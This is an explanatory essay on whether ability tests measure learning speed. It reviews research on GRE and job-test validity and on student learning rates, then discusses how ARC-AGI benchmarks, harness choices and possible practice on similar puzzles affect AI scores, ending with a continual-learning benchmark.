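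A weak test is more useful to a department that rejects most of its applicants. Kuncel and colleagues imagine a department that admits 1 in 10 applicants, when half of all applicants would do satisfactory work. If it chose at random, 50% of the students it admitted would be satisfactory. A test with a validity of 0.1 would raise this to 57%, and one with a validity of 0.41, the figure for subject tests and grades, would raise it to 78%. By the same method, a validity of 0.2 gives about 64% and 0.3 gives about 71%.

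Even when test scores correlate only modestly with success in research, high scorers can be much more likely to achieve something rare. If the correlation is 0.3, someone with an average score has about a 0.7% chance of being among the top 1% of researchers, while someone three standard deviations above average has nearly a 7% chance. This is one reason the study of precocious children could find such large differences even though the GRE correlates only weakly with success in research.

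A validity of 0.2 or 0.3 leaves 91 to 96% of the variation in outcomes unexplained, in part because research is hard to measure. According to the North Carolina study, one influential paper may represent more work than three small ones, and laboratories differ in how often they publish. In the 1966 fellowship study, the number of papers people published correlated at only 0.30 with the number of citations they received, so no test could predict both perfectly.

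Much of the variation in research success that test scores don't explain depends on what people want to do. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, tracked 2,409 precocious children and found that the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores helped predict whether their later creative work would be scientific or literary. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the women in the study earned advanced degrees at about the same rate as the men, but more of them went into fields such as law, medicine and administration. People who choose science also need to keep working at it for years, and an ability test measures little of that motivation. Good mentors and luck also matter, but a correlation between test scores and publications can't show how much of the remaining variation is due to each.

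## Whether ability tests predict because they measure learning speed

A test taken at 13 or 22 predicts research done decades later, possibly because it predicts how quickly someone will turn training into expertise. Two students may begin a doctorate in chemistry with similarly little knowledge of the subject. If one learns more from each paper and each failed experiment, the gap in their knowledge will grow every year.

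Ability tests may predict later success for reasons other than learning speed, and several of these could be true at once. High scorers may already know things that the later work requires, they may reason better on the job regardless of how they learned it, or their early advantages may continue. Any of these would make scores correlate with success even if the tests didn't measure how efficiently people acquire skills.

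### Investing ability in knowledge

The best-known version of the learning explanation comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Crystallized ability is knowledge and skill from past learning, such as vocabulary. In Cattell's investment theory, people gain crystallized ability by using their fluid ability to learn. How much they learn also depends on time, interest and teaching, so two people with the same fluid ability can know very different amounts.

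The theory explains why people get worse at unfamiliar puzzles from early adulthood while their vocabulary holds up for decades. It also explains why the two kinds of ability go together among children who have had similar lessons. But part of that link runs in the opposite direction, from learning to ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 points. A high score may therefore be partly a result of past learning.

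### From ability to job performance

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They put the predictive validity of general mental ability at 0.51 for job performance and 0.56 for performance in training. They argued that ability predicts performance because people with more of it learn a job faster and learn more of it.

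The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from path analysis, which assumes a diagram of causes and calculates how much of a correlation each route in it accounts for. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reported that in civilian jobs ability correlated at 0.80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlated at 0.80 with performance on samples of the work. If ability helped only by increasing knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance should be 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The actual correlation was 0.75, so ability seems to help in some other way too.

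The size of each route follows from the three correlations. Let d be the direct effect of ability on performance and k the effect of knowledge on performance. Then

0.75 = d + 0.80k

0.80 = k + 0.80d

Solving gives k ≈ 0.56 and d ≈ 0.31. The route through knowledge contributes 0.80 × 0.56, or about 0.44, which is nearly 60% of the total. The rest would be expected if people also reason while they work.

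*Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added experience to the diagram, using four studies with 1,474 people in total. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance, and both ability and experience improved performance largely by increasing job knowledge. When the researchers held experience constant, ability had a substantially larger effect on knowledge. This fits the learning explanation well because it suggests abler people had learned more in the same time on the job.

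*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a similar result from a smaller study over a much shorter period. In the study, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a job knowledge test, then directed trucks in a computer simulation. The knowledge test predicted their performance better than the ability test did, and knowledge accounted for the effect of ability.

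None of this measures learning speed directly. Path analysis assumes the direction of causation, and workers who knew more before they were hired might do better on both tests. The choice of outcome also matters, because some supervisors may be giving credit for sounding knowledgeable. Hunter (1983), in *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance*, combined 14 studies and found that knowledge affected supervisors' ratings several times as much as performance on work samples did. Schmidt and colleagues later confirmed this finding.

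The correlations themselves may also be too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that selection tests predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The mistake was in the correction for range restriction, which adjusts for scores varying less among the people hired than among all applicants. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of the applicants' spread, and the correction is large. But in many studies the employer hired people by some other method, such as an interview, and researchers tested them afterwards. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread then usually stays above 0.90 of the applicants' spread, so the correction should be small. Earlier reviewers had often applied the large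 correction to these studies too. With an observed correlation of 0.25, the large correction gives about 0.40 and the small one at most about 0.28.

Their revised estimate for general ability was 0.31, down from 0.51, while their estimate for job knowledge tests was 0.40. Several of the same researchers later estimated 0.22 for ability in studies from this century. Other personnel psychologists dispute the reductions, partly because the new estimates do not account for job complexity. Even at 0.22, ability tests have some predictive value. But the revisions make Hunter's 0.80s, which are also corrected correlations, an unreliable basis for saying exactly how much of the effect passes through knowledge.

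### Who improves with practice

If ability tests measure learning speed, high scorers should improve faster when everyone practises the same thing. Herbert Woodrow's *The Ability to Learn* (1946) reviewed experiments that tested this, including one of his own in which 56 people practised seven tests for 39 days and also took intelligence tests. Across these experiments, improvement correlated only weakly with intelligence scores. Improvement on one task also correlated only weakly with improvement on another, which is stronger evidence against the theory, because a general ability to learn should show up in more than one task.

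Weak correlations are partly to be expected because gains are noisy measures. Woodrow also recognised that an improvement from 40 to 45 may take more learning than an equal improvement elsewhere on the scale. He thought that converting his scores to equal steps of ability would have considerably changed his conclusions about gains. His tasks were also simple, and people may need little reasoning to get faster at them.

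Later experiments suggest that the kind of learning matters. Williams and Pearlberg (2006) asked people to learn which outcome followed each of several responses to a word, and those who learned more also scored higher on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid ability. By contrast, *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people picked up movement sequences without trying to memorise them. Nobody was consistently better at this than anyone else, although the same participants differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. An ability test may therefore predict how quickly someone learns rules and facts deliberately, but be of little use for predicting how they build skills through repetition.

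### Records from twenty-seven courses

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) set out to find fast learners and explain what made them fast. They used 27 datasets from online practice systems, covering 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students. The courses ranged from late elementary school to college, with 16 datasets in mathematics, six in languages and five in science.

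The researchers first divided each subject into small skills, which they called knowledge components. Multiplying 2 by 8 might be one and subtracting 30 from 16 another. They then fitted the model

log[p / (1 − p)] = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) · T

p is the chance that student i answers correctly on the first try, without a hint, and T is the number of times the student has already practised skill k. The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, which by assumption rise in a straight line with practice. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average θ, an adjustment θᵢ for the student and an adjustment βₖ for the skill. The second bracket is the improvement per attempt, which also has an overall average and adjustments for the student and the skill.

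A typical student began at about 65% correct, even after lectures or readings on the material, and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%. Students differed a great deal in starting knowledge but very little in learning rate. The table ranks students first by starting knowledge and then by learning rate, with the other held at its average.

| Percentile | Accuracy at the start | Attempts needed to reach 80% | Gain per attempt (percentage points) | Attempts needed to reach 80% |
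|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Ranked by starting knowledge* | | *Ranked by learning rate* | |
| 25th | 55.2% | 13.1 | 1.70 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 66.1% | 6.5 | 2.25 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 75.2% | 3.7 | 2.56 | 6.9 |

A student at the 25th percentile of learning rate needs only one more attempt than a student at the 75th, while the difference between the same percentiles of starting knowledge is more than nine attempts. The model could detect differences in learning rate where they existed. Its estimated rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students, and the differences were clear when students were simulated with very different rates.

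Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students start at different levels because some have had more chances to learn beforehand. A child who halves recipes with a parent has practised fractions before the class begins. They propose that students learn at similar rates because they can reach the same skill by different routes. A student who is unsure of negative numbers, for instance, can still follow an algebra example by using a number line. Learning rates varied more in languages, which fits this idea, because learners often have no alternative to memorising rules, such as that English speakers put "the" before the names of oceans but not lakes.

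Other researchers have found the same pattern with the same model. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali confirmed it for more than 15,000 students in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. All three work at Carnegie Learning, which sells the tutoring software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that in college chemistry, less prepared students started lower but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

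### How similar the rates really are

The students in these studies had a lot of help. Paulo Carvalho, one of the paper's co-authors, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that all the systems provided favourable conditions, including active practice and immediate feedback. Designers had already split the subject into small skills and written tasks for each. A doctoral student has to do much of this herself, and often waits months to find out whether she was right. Cronbach and Snow's *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977) found that ability tended to matter more when teaching left students to work things out alone. So people who learn at similar rates under close guidance could still learn at very different rates when doing research.

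Whether students learn at similar rates also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose one student goes from 50% to 60% correct and another from 90% to 93.1%. In log odds, they have improved equally, because each has multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.5. In percentage points, the first has gained more than three times as much. But the second has eliminated 31% of her errors, and the first only 20%. The data don't determine which of these is the true measure of learning. Even in the paper's figures, the faster students gained about 1.5 times as many percentage points per attempt as the slower ones (2.56 against 1.70), and some people would not call those rates astonishingly similar.

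Skycak's *Critique of Paper* makes a more serious objection, that the model ignores what students learn from the lesson before practice begins. Suppose two students know nothing about a topic, and the same lecture brings one to 75% and the other to 55%. The first then needs about four attempts to reach 80%, and the second about thirteen. Most people would call the first a faster learner, but the model gives both the same learning rate and records the difference as starting knowledge. The rate is also measured per attempt, so a student who takes ten minutes over each question can have the same rate as one who takes two.

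In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 26 of the datasets and found that the result depends on which answers the model includes. They first reproduced the original figures, then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rate grew by a median of 118%.

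One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, while the model fits a straight line. A line through someone's first eight attempts will be steeper than a line through 300. How long students practice also depends on how well they are doing, because many systems move them on once they have mastered a skill. A few long sequences of answers can dominate the results. In one dataset, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the answers.

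For nine datasets, Lee and colleagues could analyse short and long sequences separately. In a high school geometry course, the short sequences gave an average rate of 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.103. At those values, a student one standard deviation above average would learn about three times as fast as a student one below (0.307 against 0.101). In the long sequences from the same course, the ratio was only about 1.4. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the larger ratio is correct, and they consider how much students differ an open question. The replications cannot resolve it because they used the same model on the same kind of data.

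Small differences may also add up over years of study. At the rates in the table, a faster learner would reach 80% on 144 skills in 1,000 attempts, while a slower learner would reach it on 127. If each skill made the next a little easier, the gap would widen further. Research also draws heavily on people far above the 75th percentile. The paper's median figures are an average rate of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.015. If the rates follow a bell curve, someone three standard deviations above average would learn 1.5 times as fast as the average student.

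Koedinger and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, with good conditions and enough effort, anyone can learn anything they want. Their students had mostly met the requirements for the course, and the data cover only hours or weeks of practice. But their results put the burden of proof on people who infer learning speed from a test score, because students who know more at the start don't obviously improve faster when they practise the same skill.

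### What a vocabulary test records

A test of knowledge can predict learning because, among people with similar exposure, what someone has learned shows how well she learns. The standard example is vocabulary, which is among the best single indicators of a person's total score on intelligence tests, even though it looks like pure accumulated skill. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980) that vocabulary is a good indicator because people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, and seldom by memorising definitions. Someone who gets more from each sentence will therefore know more words than others who have read the same books.

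In the simplest version of the argument, the number of words a person knows is the number she has met multiplied by the share she learned:

knowledge = exposure × learning rate

If everyone has had the same exposure, ranking people by knowledge ranks them by learning rate. When exposure varies, the ranking gets worse. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if exposure and learning rate vary independently, the correlation between (log) knowledge and (log) learning rate is

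s_L / √(s_L² + s_E²)

where s_L and s_E are the spreads of the two logarithms. With equal exposure, the correlation is 1. If exposure varies as much as learning rate does, it is 0.71, and if exposure varies three times as much, it is 0.32.

Suppose Ana grows up in a house full of books, meets 10,000 unfamiliar words and learns 60% of them, while Ben meets only 5,000 and learns 80%. Ana knows 6,000 of the words and Ben 4,000, so Ana scores higher on a vocabulary test, although Ben is the better learner. If a school then gives them both 2,000 new words and they learn at the same rates as before, Ben will learn 1,600 and Ana 1,200.

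But suppose instead that their circumstances stay the same, and next year Ana meets 4,000 new words and Ben 2,000. Ana will learn 2,400 and Ben 1,600. Her higher test score would have correctly predicted that she would learn more, even though Ben learns faster. So predictive validity alone cannot show that a test measures learning speed. The same thing may be happening when a high scorer from a good school does well at a good university or employer.

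The work on job knowledge comes closer to a proper test because Schmidt and colleagues held experience constant. But time on the job is a rough measure of exposure, since two people with three years' experience may have done different work. Comparing a language model with a person doesn't hold exposure constant at all, because the model has read so much more that it could know far more than any adult while learning very little from each word.

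### Testing, teaching and testing again

Examiners who doubt that people have had equal exposure to the material can use dynamic testing, in which they test everyone, teach them all the same material, and then test them again. The idea owes much to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He described two children who would have scored the same on an ordinary test, because both solved problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With some help, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds.

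Many examiners count how much help a child needs instead of measuring the gain between the two tests, because gains are unreliable. They begin with a vague hint and make each one more explicit until the child can solve the problem. A child who needs two hints gets a better score than one who needs six. This method also partly avoids the ceiling problem, because the examiner can move on to a harder problem.

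Lynn Fuchs and colleagues (2008) gave 122 third-graders a dynamic test, meant to measure learning ability, on simple algebra, which none had studied at school. The children then had 16 weeks of lessons on word problems. For problems close to what the lessons had covered, the type of teaching was enough to explain how well the children did. For less familiar problems, the dynamic test helped to predict the results even after the researchers took account of language and earlier skill in mathematics. We would hope for this pattern from a measure of learning ability, because the test added most to the prediction when children had to go beyond what they had been taught.

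However, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies in *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* and found that dynamic tests predicted best for pupils with disabilities, and when the later outcome was a test of specific skills rather than a teacher's judgement or a broad standardised test. For most other pupils, a single ordinary test is much cheaper and may predict nearly as well, as the equal-exposure argument would suggest. These studies also followed schoolchildren, usually for months, so they show little about who will be good at research twenty years later.

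Ability tests predict how well people do in training and at work, probably in large part because people who score higher learn more. Researchers still dispute how much of that difference comes from learning faster and how much comes from a head start or better opportunities. Koedinger and colleagues propose counting students' chances to learn a subject before they enter a course and checking whether the count explains how much they know at the start. If it explained only a little, the case for differences in learning speed would be much stronger.

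## What the ARC puzzles show about learning unfamiliar tasks

An examiner who cannot tell how much each learner has practised can try setting tasks that nobody has practised. Chollet published such a test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles that each follow a different rule. People take about 30 seconds to solve one. In the public contests, no AI entry solved half of the private puzzles until 2024.

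### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In the miniature puzzle below, digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

```
   Example 1            Example 2            Test

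0 2 0    0 0 0       4 0 0    0 0 0       0 7 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0       0 0 0 -> 4 0 0       6 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 5    0 2 5       4 0 3    4 0 3       0 7 0    ? ? ?
```

The cells behave like falling blocks that pile up. The first example also fits the rule "put each column's colour in the bottom row and clear the rest", because both colours end up in the bottom row. The second example rules this out, because the upper 4 comes to rest on top of the lower one. In the test grid, the 6 drops to the bottom and the upper 7 lands on the lower 7, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 7 0 and 6 7 0.

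Chollet limited the ARC puzzles to Core Knowledge, so the solver needs only a few basic ideas, such as that two objects can't occupy the same place. ARC Prize points out that a puzzle with English sentences would favour any person or machine that had already learned English. The test also relies on secrecy, so although developers can study the public puzzles, official scores come from private ones.

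### From grids to games

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text hardly helped. In 2024, an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training on each puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also did much better than earlier models. Models without any such adaptation still did poorly in March 2026, so extra training data was evidently not enough.

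ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, still used grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle. In May 2025 the best models scored about 3%. Late that year ARC Prize verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system that Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

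ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The designers ban letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" from the games. They also check that the games differ, using program length much as in Chollet's theory. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. Only 25 games are public, and the other 110 are harder and deliberately different in kind.

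### Counting actions

The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many people take on their first attempt. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it (the higher of the two middle figures if their number is even). If h is this baseline and a is the system's number of actions, the level score is

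S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. A system that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. (The foundation's printed equation squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. The formula above is the version in Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*.)

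Later levels count for more, and level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. The table shows an example for a game with five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42, which is 29% of the total weight of 15. If the system had matched people on all four levels it finished, it would have scored 67%, the maximum possible because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. The overall result is the average across games.

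An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, as well as how many levels it finishes. A system that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. In the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026), "Humans score 100%" means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, not that every tester did.

Action efficiency is only partly a measure of learning efficiency, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates the two. The number of actions accounts for a system's experience inside the game but not its priors. A system that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer actions, so its score would make it look like a fast learner. Only moves in the game count, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the score either.

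### The rise in scores

All the scores in this table are for private games, under ARC Prize's common testing conditions.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A small part of the rise may come from a change in the rules. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised April paper gives the same model 0.50% under the more lenient median baseline. But this change can't explain a rise to 62.7%. Testers stop a system when it has used five times the human number of actions, so every level it finishes earns at least 4%. An average of 0.5% therefore means the early models finished very few levels.

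Progress was also sudden. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% three months after OpenAI's previous model scored 0.43%.

### What the harness contributes

Astra's other score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

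OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The post describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Its overall score in OpenAI's own test was 38.3%, compared with 7.8% under the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

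Chollet accepted much of the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. He does allow general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

Some popular comparisons are misleading because they use scores from different harnesses. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did too. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none". Keeping a good record of the game therefore seems to help much more than thinking longer about each move.

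The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a system with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A harness that discards the system's conclusions also prevents some of the in-context learning the test is meant to measure.

A harness built for particular games can raise a model's score on those games without helping it on others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that people had supplied the strategy. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. TNW mentions that Opus 5 cleared every level with an Nvidia harness, but Banwait lists that result as self-reported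 and limited to public games, so it isn't comparable with the model's 30.2% on private ones.

Banwait's paper, from November 2026, also suggests that some early failures came from misreading the grid. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the opening level of a game as a table of numbers and used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and 6 when it also had a written description and could run code. People take about 10. The foundation denies that perception limits the models, because some succeed with the right harness. But the Duke harness also let the model analyse the grids with code, which may have compensated for poor perception. A single trial on one level can't settle this. If the pattern holds more widely, some of the rise since March would reflect better reading of the grid and would be little evidence of better learning.

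The same paper describes a small open system that scored 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's contest, which gives entrants one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. The winner of the contest's first round had scored 1.21. On the public games, Banwait's system averaged 59.4% in a single pass. It may have scored lower on the hidden games partly because its design drew on the public ones, but the hidden games are also harder, and there are probably more of them to play in the same nine hours.

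### Better learners

The simplest explanation of the rising scores is that models have become better at working out new rules. They had never seen the private games, which the foundation designed to differ from the public ones. ARC Prize says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra, which, like Astra's rules and shorthand, would be of no use to a system that was just trying buttons.

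Astra also took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the adapter runs, because playing that efficiently would have scored far more than 62.7%. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, calls the result a step change in both a model's ability to solve new environments and how efficiently it learns to solve them.

The costs fit this explanation too. Under the Standard harness, Astra's run cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 at the maximum, although the higher setting produced the better score. More thought per move led to fewer moves, which is what we would expect if the model was forming good hypotheses. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost far less. They received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes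 to at most about $21 a game. The model's higher cost would matter to an employer, but it is not evidence against learning as Chollet defines it.

### Better-prepared players

The other explanation is that the models scored well because developers had trained them on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation itself believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times can produce so many puzzles that every private test puzzle resembles one the model has practised. Keeping the test puzzles secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of preparation.

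The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that it included synthetic ones, because the model could have learned the colours from the public puzzles. It also doesn't show how much the training raised the score. Nvidia's team, which won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, is a clearer case because it openly used synthetic puzzles, together with test-time training.

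Developers could use the same method on ARC-AGI-3, because a program can check whether a player has won. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain, and there is no evidence that the company trained it on the actual test games.

The best independent evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, which was not statistically different from the scores of two rival models, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of a particular genre.

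Kamradt replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. These points suggest that the model became somewhat better at new games in general and much better at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but how much each contributed to the gain is unknown.

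TNW also reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broad measure of what models can do, the same as the model it replaced. A large gain on ARC with none on the Index could mean that the improvement was narrow. It is also the result ARC's designers would hope to see if learning had improved, because ARC is supposed to measure something that tests of accumulated skill miss.

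The two explanations are hard to separate. If practice on many invented games teaches a model to explore a new game, test its guesses and abandon the wrong ones, then the developers have given it a way of learning, which Chollet wants to credit. Human testers have probably also learned from earlier video games to try each key once.

### Evidence that could decide it

The most useful evidence would be results from many kinds of unfamiliar task, written by different people and kept private until after a model's release. A new model should improve by similar amounts on all of them if models have become better learners, but by less on tasks less like ARC if the scores come from practice on similar puzzles. Witness is one such test, but one set of games isn't enough to measure how quickly the benefit of that practice shrinks as tasks become less similar.

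Examiners could also write games that look familiar but follow different rules. In a game that resembles a maze, for example, the player might win by touching the walls. A system that relied on practised patterns would keep avoiding the walls, while a good learner would notice after a few moves that this wasn't working. The number of actions a system took before changing its strategy would measure learning more directly than its total score.

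For each game, the foundation estimates the fewest actions that a player who knows the rules would need, and it records the fewest that any tester took on each level at the first attempt. The difference is roughly how many actions people need to learn how the game works. A system that regularly needed less exploration than the best tester might be reasoning extremely well from the first picture, or it might have encountered the mechanics before. The cap on level scores hides such cases, so an examiner would have to look at the action counts.

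Only developers can run the cleanest experiment. They could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one never practises on puzzle games, and then test both on private games. The difference in scores would show how much the practice helped.

ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's results as proof of general intelligence. It notes that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It says it is exploring how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation.

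## What tests of repeated practice have found

A player gets to know an ARC-AGI-3 game in one session, but a new employee has months to get better at a job. An examiner can test for this slower kind of learning by giving an AI system a long series of related tasks and tracking its scores. The scores alone don't show whether the system learned, because easier later tasks could raise them without any learning, and harder ones could keep them flat even if it did learn.

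### Isolating what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* avoids both problems by comparing each system's scores with and without its earlier experience. But raw gains are hard to compare, because a system that starts at 0.80 out of 1 can't gain more than 0.20. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalized gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

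A system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%, and so does one that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 (0.05/0.20). The physicist Richard Hake used this measure in 1998 to compare ways of teaching mechanics to about 6,000 students.

These two improvements need not be treated as equal. If the scores are success rates, the first system learned more on the log-odds scale that Koedinger and colleagues used for students. The last few tasks a system fails may also be the hardest to learn.

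### Forty questions about one database

In one of the benchmark's six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. Asawa and colleagues gave the columns cryptic names and added traps, such as listing prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments.

The system may run up to 15 exploratory searches before answering each question. A correct answer after q searches scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. A system that remembers which column marks verified purchases can count them with one search and score 0.93, while one that has to find the column again might need three searches and score 0.80. After question 20, current electronics prices move to a new column but the old column remains, so a system that keeps using the old one will give out-of-date prices.

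Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best on this task, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. It scored 22.05 out of 40 points with its experience and 8.20 without it. It therefore gained 13.85 of the 31.80 points available above its score without experience, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

The other five tasks involve radio signals, software bugs, disease studies, poker and furniture sales. In the June 2026 results, the best average gain across all six tasks was 25.4%, achieved by Sonnet 4.6 when its input included the complete record of its earlier work. The published totals imply that its gains varied widely by task, with about 71% on furniture sales, 25% on the database, 7% on the disease studies and 3% at poker. Without the sales task, the average would be about 16%.

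The table shows how the average gain depended on the way a system kept its experience.

| Way of keeping experience | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete history in the input | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Developer's own coding harness, which condenses the history | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | 8.6% | – |
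| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the notepad and of ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run with GPT-5.4 as the plain history did. But Mem0 tied with plain history on average and did better on the database task, gaining about 36% against 24%. The margins of error on the two averages are wide, at about 6 and 9 percentage points.

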